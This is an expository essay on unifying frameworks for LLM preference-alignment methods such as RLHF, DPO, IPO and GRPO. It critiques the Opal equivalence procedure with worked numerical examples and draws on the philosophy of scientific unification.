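# What unifying frameworks reveal and conceal when alignment methods are compared

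## How language models are trained on preferences and steered

Given a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of each token in a response gives the probability of the whole response, so the model defines a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$, called the policy, $\pi(y \mid x)$. Developers first train the model to predict text from the internet. This gives it wide knowledge, but continuing a web page is a different task from doing what a user asks. Alignment methods bring the model's behaviour closer to what people want. Most of them change the model's weights, the numbers that are set during training. Steering methods leave the weights unchanged and alter the computation while the model runs.

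Since 2023, researchers have proposed alignment methods faster than anyone has compared them. Some have tried to build unifying frameworks, in which a formula, model or protocol covers several methods as special cases. Judging such a framework requires knowing what the methods do, starting with the training recipe that most of them simplify or replace.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and rewards

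In the best-known version of the recipe, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate given responses. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers for a training set covering about 13,000 prompts, and training raised the probability of each answer by minimizing $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Xiao, Wang and colleagues point out that SFT trains only on good responses, so the model gets no information about bad ones.

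Comparisons supply that information, and people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an excellent one. A preference pair consists of a prompt, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, a manual page for the company's open training library, gives a minimal example in which the prompt is "The sky is", the preferred continuation is "blue" and the rejected one is "green". InstructGPT's labelers ranked four to nine responses at a time, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs.

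From the pairs, developers fit a reward model, which gives a response a score $r(x,y)$ meant to reflect how much people prefer it. It is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Nobody ever tells it what the right number is. It has only the choices, and to get from choices to scores one needs an assumption about how the two are related. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

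$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The left side is the chance that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If one response scores 1 point higher than the other, the chance that the judge prefers it is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%. With no gap the chance is 50%, and with a gap of 3 it is 95%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 5 and 4 give the same probability as scores of 1 and 0.

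Fitting the reward model means minimizing $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs. The margin is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. The loss is 0.31 for a pair with a margin of 1 and 1.31 for a pair with a margin of −1, and training adjusts the scores most for pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order.

The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. This matches the 73% above only by coincidence. If two labelers choose independently with the Bradley–Terry probability, they agree only 61% of the time at a gap of 1 ($0.73^2 + 0.27^2$), and 73% agreement would require a gap of about 1.6 on every pair. Ouyang and colleagues also trained reward models on some labelers and tested them on others. The models predicted the new labelers' choices 69.6% of the time, which is not far below the rate at which labelers agreed with each other.

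Lambert, in *Lecture 2* of a course on training models from human feedback, calls the Bradley–Terry assumption "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". It is easy to construct preferences that violate it. If most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no assignment of scores can reproduce the majority preference in all three comparisons, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. Statisticians call a target realizable if the class of models in use contains it, and call the model misspecified if it does not. Circular preferences are not realizable by any Bradley–Terry model, no matter how large the network that computes the scores or how many pairs the labelers supply.

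### The RLHF objective

With a reward model in hand, developers train the policy to produce responses that score well. They do not simply maximize the score. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big],$$

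that is, the expected reward minus $\beta$ times a distance from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The reference policy is a fixed model, usually the one that came out of SFT. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses that the trained policy itself produces. A response that the policy has made ten times as likely as it was under the reference adds $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ to the average whenever it comes up, and with $\beta = 0.1$ this costs 0.23 points of reward. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to where it started and a small one lets it roam.

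*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the KL penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, so a policy that moves away from such text will produce bad responses that score well. Without the penalty, the policy can also collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

Because a response is a string of discrete tokens, developers cannot differentiate through the sampling step, so they use reinforcement learning. The algorithm used here, proximal policy optimization (PPO), samples responses from the current policy, scores them, shifts the policy toward those that scored well, and repeats. Fitting a reward model and then optimizing the policy against it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Labelers preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model, which was trained this way, to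 those of plain GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They even preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

The InstructGPT objective had an additional term for ordinary text prediction, which Ouyang and colleagues added because RLHF alone had made the model worse at several public language benchmarks. Later papers, including one by Rafailov and colleagues, omit this term. Most unifications therefore start from a simplified version of the objective the InstructGPT team used.

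Rafailov and colleagues derived direct preference optimization (DPO) from this objective. DPO trains the policy on preference pairs with an ordinary classification loss, without a separate reward model or any sampling during training. It replaces the reward model's score with an implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$, which is high for responses that training has made more likely than they were under the reference policy.

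In its basic form, DPO learns from offline data, which are preference pairs collected before training, while PPO learns from on-policy data, which are responses sampled from the model during training. This difference is easy to overlook when the two objectives are written side by side, because it lies in the distribution over which the expectation is taken rather than the expression inside it.

### Activations and steering vectors

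Steering works on a different part of the system, the model's activations. An activation is the vector of numbers that a layer computes for each token as the model processes a text. It represents the context so far, and later layers use it to predict the next token.

A steering vector is a fixed vector added to the activations at a chosen layer to change the model's behaviour. In the simplest method described in *From Weights to Activations* (2026), one runs the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracts one set of activations from the other. Averaging over many contrasting examples gives a more robust vector. Steering leaves the weights unchanged. The same vector can have different effects in different contexts, because its effect depends on the activation it is added to and on everything the network computes afterwards (*Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*,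 2026).

### Why unification became attractive

According to Lambert, in *Lecture 6* of the same course, many groups outside the large companies were struggling to reproduce RLHF at all when DPO appeared in May 2023, and most open models labelled "aligned" had only been through SFT. It took until the autumn to find data and settings that made DPO work. A "zoo" of variants, as Lambert calls it, followed, many of them differing from DPO by a line of code. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) lists the methods of that time in a table of several dozen rows. The DPO program in Hugging Face's library now has a single setting that lets the user choose among fifteen named losses, one of which is plain SFT.

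Nearly every variant came with evidence that it beat DPO. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata et al., 2024) explains that this evidence was hard to combine because the papers differed in base model, training data, experimental set-up and evaluation metric, and testing every method against every other would take too many resources. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2025) likewise describes a "fragmented literature" in which it is unclear which design choices bring the improvement.

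Some variants also overlapped without anyone pointing it out. ORPO merges SFT and preference training into one stage and compares the odds of the two responses. Zhao and colleagues rewrote its preference term and found that, when the preferred response has a small lead, it behaves much like DPO without a reference policy and with each log-probability divided by response length. Dividing by length is a central idea of SimPO, which came out after ORPO. The rewriting revealed an overlap that benchmark scores could not have shown, and it might have saved someone some work.

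A common set-up has since formed, mostly by habit, but it varies more than it appears to. Two papers follow SimPO's experiments but start from different versions of Llama 3 and Mistral. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) uses base versions that have gone through SFT on a public dataset. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the ready-made instruction-following versions, and compares its loss with most rivals only indirectly, through SimPO's published results. The two papers' results therefore cannot be compared directly.

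### Three things that go by one name

The phrase "unifying framework" covers three different kinds of work, and they support different conclusions.

One kind of unifying framework is a formula that has existing methods as special cases. Zhao and colleagues write several losses as the average of $f(\text{margin})$, where the margin is the difference in implicit reward between the preferred and the rejected response. A logistic $f$ gives DPO, and a squared or hinge-shaped $f$ gives two alternatives to it. *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One* (2025) recovers eight algorithms from one expression by changing only a "prior" distribution over responses. A shared formula can also cover steering. *Why Steering Works* (2026) observes that adding a fixed vector to the output of a linear layer is arithmetically the same as changing the layer's bias, a constant that training could also have set.

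The claim that several alignment methods fit one formula is algebraic, so if the algebra is right, no experiment can refute it. It can still be nearly uninformative, because the more the formula leaves unspecified, the less we learn about a method from knowing that it fits. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) places five methods under one general objective, but one of them, KTO, needs only a "good" or "bad" label on each response, while the others need pairs of responses. That difference matters more than the shared objective to someone deciding what data to collect.

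A framework can also be a model of how the data were produced. The clearest example is Bradley–Terry, which describes how a judge with hidden scores makes choices. Any method that assumes Bradley–Terry makes the same assumptions about the judge. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, similarly presents PPO and DPO as ways of learning a policy from pairwise comparisons under particular structural assumptions. Such a model describes how people choose, and the description can be false. If it is, the methods built on it may fail in the same way or in different ways, and knowing that they share a model is not enough to tell which.

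Another unifying framework is the shared test protocol, which puts methods through the same training and evaluation. Gorbatovski and colleagues give every method a separate SFT stage followed by offline training on pairs, and tune a strength parameter $\beta$ for each. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) instead holds the DPO training procedure fixed and varies only the dataset. A protocol produces measurements, which algebra and a theory of the judge cannot, but sometimes a method has to be altered to fit it. ORPO originally had no separate SFT stage and no $\beta$. Gorbatovski and colleagues moved its SFT term into a separate stage and added a $\beta$, so their main comparison uses a modified version of ORPO. They disclose this, and the change improved ORPO's results, but rankings from such a test apply only to the methods as altered.

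Two methods with a common form might share an optimum, produce the same model from the same data, or only be expressible in the same symbols. People easily confuse these possibilities. Rafailov and colleagues write that DPO implicitly optimizes the same objective as RLHF. Lambert derives the same equivalence step by step but judges DPO to be a path to a solid model, not to the best one. Both can be right, because the equivalence concerns the policy that would be optimal under certain assumptions, while Lambert is talking about the models that actual training runs produce. The equivalence therefore doesn't show that a developer may use whichever method is cheaper.

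## What it means for two methods to be the same

People who call two alignment methods "the same" may be making any of at least five claims:

1. *Same ranking*: given two responses, both methods score the same one higher.
2. *Same optimum*: with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, both methods would end at the same policy, provided certain assumptions hold.
3. *Same expression*: the two loss functions turn out to be one formula once someone rearranges the terms.
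4. *Same gradients*: given the same data and the same starting weights, both methods change the weights in the same way.
5. *Same behaviour*: the models that come out of real training runs act alike, or at least score alike on some test.

Most claims on the list are stronger than the one before. For example, two methods with the same optimum must also have the same ranking. The order is not strict, though, because two methods can share an expression but have different optima if they apply it to different data, and two models can behave alike after training on unrelated objectives.

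A small example separates the claims. Take a prompt with only two possible responses, A and B, to which the reference policy gives equal probability, and suppose that 70% of raters prefer A. Set β to 1, so that the margin $m$ is the log of the odds the trained policy gives A over B. DPO's logistic loss then averages

$$0.7\log(1+e^{-m}) + 0.3\log(1+e^{m}),$$

which is lowest where $\sigma(m) = 0.7$, at $m = \log(7/3) \approx 0.85$. IPO (identity preference optimization), another member of the convex loss family to which DPO belongs, uses the squared loss $(m-1)^2$. Raters who prefer B contribute the same loss with the sign of the margin reversed, so the average is $0.7(m-1)^2 + 0.3(-m-1)^2$. Its minimum is at $m = 0.7 - 0.3 = 0.40$.

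| Raters who prefer A | Best margin, logistic loss | Policy's probability of A | Best margin, squared loss | Policy's probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 0.20 | 55% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 70% | 0.40 | 60% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 95% | 0.90 | 71% |
| 100% | no finite value | approaches 100% | 1.00 | 73% |

In every row, both losses rank A first but yield different policies. Either loss works if the model only needs to score A above B, but the logistic loss is the better choice if the policy should reflect how divided the raters are. With only one label per pair, however, every pair looks unanimous, and the squared loss's finite target becomes appealing.

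Two losses can also have different expressions but the same optimum. The squared error in the predicted probability, $0.7(1-\sigma(m))^2 + 0.3\,\sigma(m)^2$, is minimized at $\sigma(m) = 0.7$, just as the logistic loss is. But the optima can differ when the model cannot fit the data. Suppose 70% of raters prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer A to C. No Bradley–Terry scores reproduce this, because a 70% preference requires a score gap of about 0.85, and two such gaps add up to 1.69, which would imply 84% for A over C. The best fit puts A 0.58 above B under the logistic loss and 0.60 above B under the squared error, a small difference.

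Gradients determine the path training takes. At a margin of 0, where training starts, the slope of the logistic loss is −0.5 and that of the squared loss is −2, so the squared loss pushes four times as hard. When the preferred response is already ahead by a margin of 3, the slopes are −0.05 and +4, so the logistic loss keeps widening the margin slightly while the squared loss narrows it.

Measured behaviour is noisy and depends on the learning rate, the length of the run and the test as well as the loss. Two models with identical true win rates of 50%, each tested on 200 separate prompts, will differ by 5 percentage points or more about a third of the time. A close result or a modest gap on a benchmark is therefore only weak evidence about whether two losses are the same.

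### The Opal procedure

In *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, Gaikwad tries to settle by calculation whether two objectives are the same. Gaikwad's procedure, Opal, takes a preference loss and returns either a standard form, which can be compared with those of other losses, or a witness, a small concrete example proving that the loss has no such form.

Opal starts from a score for each response and the margin between two responses, $\Delta(y,z)$. It then describes a loss as a sequence of three operations on that margin:

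- $\mathrm{Add}[\phi]$ turns $\Delta(y,z)$ into $\Delta(y,z) + \phi(y) - \phi(z)$. This covers penalties that attach to single responses, such as one for length.
- $\mathrm{Reweight}[\omega]$ multiplies the margin by a weight $\omega$.
- $\mathrm{Link}[g]$ applies a function $g$ to the margin. The loss function itself is a link.

DPO starts with $\beta \log \pi(y \mid x)$ as the score, subtracts $\beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$, and uses the logistic loss as the link.

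A method is reducible, meaning it has a standard form, if it meets three conditions. Every added term must be a difference between two scores (transitivity). Every weight may depend on the prompt but not on which two responses are being compared (pair-independence). Every link must be strictly monotone, so that a larger margin always moves the result in the same direction (monotonicity).

Transitivity has a neat test. If margins come from scores, then for any three responses

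$$\Delta(a,b) + \Delta(b,c) + \Delta(c,a) = 0,$$

because each score appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Say $a$ leads $b$ by 2 and $b$ leads $c$ by 3. Then $a$ must lead $c$ by 5, and the sum is $2 + 3 - 5 = 0$. If $a$ leads $c$ by only 4, the sum is 1 and no set of scores can produce these margins. The order $a, b, c$ is still perfectly consistent in that case, so the test is stricter than the word "transitivity" suggests. It checks that the sizes of the margins add up as well as their directions.

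For a reducible method, Opal merges the operations. Successive added terms sum to one, and successive weights multiply into one. An addition can move ahead of a weighting if it absorbs the weight, since $2(\Delta + \phi(y) - \phi(z))$ equals $2\Delta + 2\phi(y) - 2\phi(z)$. This leaves one addition, one weight and one link, in that order:

$$\mathrm{Add}[\Phi] \circ \mathrm{Reweight}[s(x)] \circ \mathrm{Link}[g].$$

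Adding a constant to every score changes no margin, so one ambiguity remains. Opal removes it by shifting all the scores equally so that they sum to zero. Scores of 5, 4 and 0 become 2, 1 and −3, and so do scores of 6, 5 and 1. The program then computes a hash, a short code that identifies the resulting form, and methods with the same hash count as equivalent.

Gaikwad ran 33 methods through the procedure. Most of the names matter here only as labels.

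| Verdict | Methods |
|---|---|
| Same form as DPO | DPO, SPPO, Nash-MD, INPO, DNO, APO, RSO, XPO, cDPO, rDPO |
| Reducible to another form | SimPO and ORPO share one, IPO and IPO-MD share one, and eleven methods each have their own |
| Irreducible because weights depend on the group of responses | GRPO, RLOO |
| Irreducible because weights depend on the pair | KTO, WPO, BCO |
| Labelled irreducible, but outside Opal's scope | RTO, PPO, ReMax |

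In total, 25 methods are reducible, with 14 forms between them, and eight are irreducible. The most detailed witness concerns GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. GRPO samples a group of responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If a group contains only $a$, with a reward of 1.0, and $b$, with a reward of 0.6, their normalized values are 1 and −1, a margin of 2. Adding two responses with rewards of 0.3 and −0.2 reduces the margin between $a$ and $b$ to about 0.9. This cannot happen in a reducible method, where the margin depends only on the prompt and the two responses being compared. GRPO's expression is therefore not DPO's, but the two may still be close in some other sense, and some researchers have described GRPO as DPO in disguise.

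KTO fails for a different reason. It weights gains above a reference point differently from losses below it, so for the same prompt, a pair above that point can count for more or less than a pair below it.

PPO, ReMax and RTO violate none of the conditions. PPO and ReMax weight each sampled response separately, without forming a margin between two responses. RTO works token by token, so it produces a sequence of margins, while Opal requires a single number. Gaikwad points out that "irreducible" needs careful reading in these cases. The caution matters because Opal cannot test the best-known equivalence in the field, between DPO and RLHF with PPO. That equivalence concerns a shared optimum, and comparing expressions can neither confirm nor refute it.

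### Where Opal's verdicts go wrong or fall short

Gaikwad defines equivalence as agreement on how to order responses and on the best decision. Elsewhere the paper calls methods with the same hash algebraically identical, and it concludes that equivalent methods share a global optimum. These are different claims, as DPO and IPO show. Both methods use the same score and differ only in the link. They should be equivalent under the paper's statement that two reducible methods are equivalent if and only if they share the same $\Phi$, but they have different hashes because the hash also includes the link.

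The proof has a gap at the same place. It moves from "the margins have the same signs" to "the scores are the same", but the supporting argument assumes that the margins are also the same size. For example, the scores (3, 0, −3) and (3, −1, −2) both sum to zero and put three responses in the same order, but they differ. The paper also records IPO as passing the monotonicity condition, which it should have failed. IPO's loss $(\Delta - 1)^2$ falls until the margin reaches 1 and then rises, so margins of 0 and 2 have the same loss.

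An appendix makes the stronger claim that two objectives with the same canonical form and strictly increasing links have gradients of the same sign and the same stationary points. If the form includes the link, this compares an objective with itself. If it doesn't, the claim is false whenever raters disagree. In the 70% example, replacing the logistic loss with the exponential loss $e^{-m}$ halves the optimal margin to 0.42, even though both losses are strictly increasing in $-m$. At a margin of 0.6, the logistic loss therefore pushes the margin up and the exponential loss pushes it down. The merging of operations and the GRPO witness are still sound, but "equivalent" in the paper guarantees a shared optimum only when the links also match.

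The pairing of SimPO and ORPO is harder to defend because, as Gaikwad describes them, the two methods can rank the same responses differently. SimPO scores a response by its log-probability divided by its length, and ORPO by the odds $\pi/(1-\pi)$. Suppose response A has 10 tokens and a log-probability of −20, and response B has 40 tokens and a log-probability of −60. SimPO scores B higher, at −1.5 per token against −2 for A, but ORPO scores A far higher.

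On a more charitable reading, ORPO's $\pi$ is the average probability per token, which fits the resemblance between the two methods that Zhao and colleagues found. Both scores then rise with the same quantity, so the rankings agree, but the margins still differ. For average probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, the difference in logs is 0.22 and the difference in log-odds is 0.41. For 0.9 and 0.8, they are 0.12 and 0.81. The pair with the smaller SimPO margin has the larger ORPO margin, so no β or monotone link can turn one into the other. The shared hash looks like a mistake, or a simplification that removed the difference.

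SPPO and Nash-MD are the most interesting members of DPO's class because they come from game theory. Both are designed to find a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy would beat in more than half of comparisons. Gaikwad writes SPPO's margin "after simplification", rearranges it into DPO's, and concludes that switching between the two methods leaves the optimization target unchanged. The paper does not show the simplification, but even if it is right and both methods use the same expression, the conclusion about the target doesn't follow.

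In the earlier example with two responses, 70% of raters prefer A. The equilibrium is to answer A every time, because A wins most comparisons, while DPO stops at a 70% probability of A. But if training runs in rounds, with each round using the previous round's policy as its reference, the policy moves toward the equilibrium. The formula is still DPO's, but each round adds another 0.85 to the log-odds of A, so its probability rises from 70% to 84% to 93%.

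With circular preferences, the two targets can differ even in which response is most common. Suppose 90% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. The equilibrium gives A and B a probability of one sixth each and C two thirds. If DPO trains on equal numbers of each comparison, with β at 1 and a uniform reference policy, it ends with A at 48%, C at 31% and B at 21%. If the equilibrium policy instead generates the pairs and serves as the reference, each response wins exactly half of its comparisons with the policy's own samples, so the gradient of DPO's loss is zero and the policy doesn't change. This doesn't show that training would reach the equilibrium, but it does show that the choice of response generator and reference model can make the game-theoretic solution a fixed point of DPO without changing the loss.

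Opal's standard form consists of a score, a weight and a link. It leaves out the expectation over data, so it can't represent either choice. This is also why APO and XPO, which the paper classes as online methods, can share a hash with offline DPO. Suppose a fixed dataset compares only A and B, while the model can also produce C. A policy that assigns probabilities of 35%, 15% and 50% to A, B and C has the same DPO loss as one that assigns 7%, 3% and 90%, because the odds of A over B are the same. A method that sampled from the second policy would produce C 90% of the time, so raters would soon judge C too.

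Gaikwad also acknowledges that equivalent methods can differ in the size of their gradients, their sensitivity to outliers and the weights they converge to, and that the equivalence applies to the case of unlimited data. Gaikwad advises practitioners to choose among equivalent methods for numerical stability and ease of implementation, without expecting a better final result. This is good advice for two losses with the same score, link, data and reference policy, but it is too strong for the ten methods in DPO's class.

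### Unification and explanation

Even a correct equivalence between two methods may explain little. Philosophers of science have long disagreed about when a single description of many things helps us understand them, and their disagreement is relevant to how much we should expect from a unifying framework.

Friedman (1974) argued in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* that science produces understanding by reducing the number of independent facts that people have to accept without explanation. His main example is the kinetic theory of gases, which treats a gas as a collection of moving molecules. The Boyle–Charles law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, can then be derived from the laws of mechanics. Friedman says that this derivation alone would only replace one brute fact with another. The theory reduces the number of brute facts because the same laws also explain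 Graham's law of diffusion, the heat capacities of gases, the orbits of planets and the motion of falling bodies.

Counting facts is hard because anyone can join four laws with "and" and call the result a single law. Friedman's answer is to count only independently acceptable statements. Roughly, two statements are independent if there are grounds for accepting one that are not already grounds for accepting the other. The joined sentence splits into four such statements, so it still counts as four. On this account, a law explains others if adding it lowers the minimum number of independent statements needed to cover its consequences. Friedman admits to having little illuminating to say about what independent acceptability is, and the technical definition ran into difficulties, but the problem of the joined sentence remained.

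Some unifications of preference losses are much like that joined sentence. Writing DPO and IPO as averages of $f(\text{margin})$ replaces two formulas with a template and two choices of $f$, and one still has to look up each $f$ and work out what it does. A theorem about every loss in the template is much more useful. For example, if a response never appears in the preference pairs, no loss that depends only on the implicit reward margins within those pairs can determine its probability. This holds for DPO, IPO and any new variant that fits the template, so it doesn't have to be rediscovered for each one.

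Kitcher's *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989) moved the emphasis from the number of facts to the number of argument patterns. For example, replacing the specific terms in "Organisms homozygous for the sickling allele develop sickle-cell anemia" with letters gives "Organisms homozygous for A develop P". Filling instructions restrict what may replace the letters. Here, A must be replaced by the name of an allele (a version of a gene) and P by the name of an observable trait. A full argument pattern is a series of such lettered sentences, with filling instructions and a statement of which sentences are premises and which follow from others. Kitcher holds that science unifies when it derives many conclusions from few patterns.

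Taken alone, that rule absurdly favors the pattern "α, therefore α", because this single pattern yields every accepted statement as a conclusion. Kitcher raised the case in 1981, as Gijsbers recounts in *Why Unification Is Neither Necessary nor Sufficient for Explanation*. Kitcher's remedy is to require that patterns be stringent, meaning hard to satisfy. Kitcher observes that a pattern with no requirements on form or vocabulary admits any argument, while one with the tightest possible requirements fits only one argument and unifies nothing. Unifying power therefore rises with the number of conclusions and with stringency, and falls with the number of patterns. Kitcher gives no general way to trade these off, or to compare two patterns when each is stricter in a different respect.

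The same essay gives an example of a theory with an unrestricted slot. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen analysed explanations as answers to why-questions, where part of each question is a "relevance relation" that determines what counts as an answer. He put no limits on that relation, and Kitcher shows that one can therefore choose a relation under which any true statement explains any other.

Kitcher also requires consistency in applying a pattern. Someone who accepts a derivation of the path of Mars as an explanation can't reject a derivation of the path of Venus from the same pattern. The same rule helps rebut selective claims about alignment methods. If someone argues that DPO and a new method will produce the same policy because they share a template, the argument should also hold for DPO and IPO, and the 70% example proves that it doesn't.

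*Unifying Scientific Theories* (Morrison, 2000) argues that the mechanisms that unify theories are often not the ones that explain why things happen. A central case is James Clerk Maxwell's theory, which brought electricity, magnetism and light under one set of equations. The chapter *Maxwell's Unification of Electromagnetism and Optics* notes that the theory took 15 years to win acceptance on the Continent after Maxwell published his treatise in 1873. Even its advocates, including Maxwell, did not offer its unifying power as evidence that it was true.

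Morrison distinguishes reductive unification, which shows that two kinds of phenomena are really one kind, from synthetic unification, which describes them in one theoretical framework. *Critical Discussion of Unifying Scientific Theories* (2001), a sceptical review in the journal *Erkenntnis*, finds the distinction interesting but objects that Morrison faults theories for not explaining while declining to say what an explanation is. It also objects that Friedman never claimed unification was enough to make a theory acceptable. Both objections seem fair, but neither undermines the distinction, which fits alignment methods well. A proof that two methods have the same loss, when both use the same data and reference policy, would be reductive. A template with a different $f$ for each method is synthetic, because the methods still differ as much as they did before.

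### The stringency test

Kitcher's demand provides a practical test for unifying frameworks. If a framework could accommodate any method, a developer learns nothing about a particular method from the fact that it fits. To apply the test, one looks for a method that does not fit the framework, then works out what fitting implies about the methods that do.

Opal passes the test only in part. Gaikwad presents its three operations, Add, Reweight and Link, as complete, in that they can express any pairwise loss based on margins. But if weights may vary from pair to pair, Reweight alone can turn any nonzero margin $\Delta$ into any other margin $M$, with the weight $M/\Delta$. We therefore learn nothing about a loss from the fact that it can be written with these operations. The three conditions are informative. Pair-independence excludes GRPO and KTO, and if a loss satisfies it, a developer knows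 that adding responses to a batch will not change the margin between two others.

Restricting $f$ similarly makes the template $f(\text{margin})$ more informative. An unrestricted $f$ could even reward the model for ranking pairs backwards. Requiring $f$ to be decreasing excludes that, but also excludes IPO. Requiring $f$ to be convex instead allows IPO but excludes losses that level off for badly misranked pairs, and a developer might want such losses when many of the labels are wrong.

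## The derivation of DPO and the family of losses built on it

Researchers generalized DPO to get the template $f(\text{margin})$. DPO's derivation shows where the margin comes from and which assumptions give it meaning.

### From the RLHF objective to a classification loss

Rafailov and colleagues start from the RLHF objective. For a single prompt, with $x$ left out of the notation, it is

$$\max_\pi \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

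Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum, and the reward can then move inside the logarithm:

$$\min_\pi \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

This would be a KL divergence if the denominator summed to 1 over all responses. Dividing it by its sum, $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, makes it a probability distribution, and the expression becomes

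$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z, \qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

$Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is zero only when its two distributions are identical, so the optimum is $\pi^*$. This step assumes an unrestricted policy that can be any distribution over responses, but a real network may be unable to represent $\pi^*$.

Suppose three responses have reference probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% and rewards of 1, 2 and 0. With β at 1, $Z$ is 3.78 and the optimal probabilities are 36%, 59% and 5%. With β at 0.1, the optimal probability of the second response rises to 99.99%.

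Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z.$$

This line assumes *full support*, meaning that the reference policy gives every response a probability above zero, because otherwise the ratio is undefined. Even with full support, the formula can't be used in practice to compute a reward, because $Z$ is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens.

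But $Z$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another:

$$r(y_w) - r(y_l) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}.$$

In the example, the implicit rewards of the first two responses are −0.33 and 0.67. Both are 1.33 below the true rewards, so the difference between them is still 1. This step of the derivation requires only two responses to the same prompt and no new assumption.

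Next comes *Bradley–Terry*, the assumption that the chance of preferring $y_w$ is $\sigma$ of this difference. It turns the policy into a prediction of what judges will choose. The last step replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and fits it to the recorded choices by maximum likelihood:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\log\Big(1+e^{-(\hat r(y_w)-\hat r(y_l))}\Big)\Big], \qquad \hat r(y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big).$$

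The average runs over the preference pairs, $\hat r$ is the implicit reward, and $\log(1+e^{-m})$ is another way of writing $-\log\sigma(m)$.

We must also assume *a perfect fit* for the minimum of this loss to be $\pi^*$. This means that there are enough comparisons to link all the responses, the model class contains $\pi^*$, and the optimizer finds the global minimum.

RLHF fits its reward model with the same logistic loss that DPO uses, and replacing a reward with its optimal policy doesn't change the loss's value. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, prove that DPO and two-stage RLHF therefore share an optimal policy even when judges' preferences violate Bradley–Terry, provided some finite reward function minimizes the loss. Bradley–Terry is needed for the stronger claim that this policy is optimal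 for a reward the judges actually have.

### Why a unanimous preference defeats the penalty

The proviso about finite rewards matters more than it seems to. To study it, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed a broader objective, ΨPO, in which a function of the preference probability takes the place of the reward:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y\succ y')\big)\big] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

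Here $p(y\succ y')$ is the share of judges who prefer $y$ to $y'$, $\mu$ is the distribution that produced the responses in the dataset, $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function, and $\tau$ plays the role of β. If $\Psi$ is the log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, and Bradley–Terry holds, then $\Psi$ equals $r(y)-r(y')$. Averaging over $y'$ leaves $r(y)$ minus a constant, which gives the RLHF objective again. RLHF and DPO are therefore the log-odds case of ΨPO. Winata and colleagues note that this correspondence requires Bradley–Terry.

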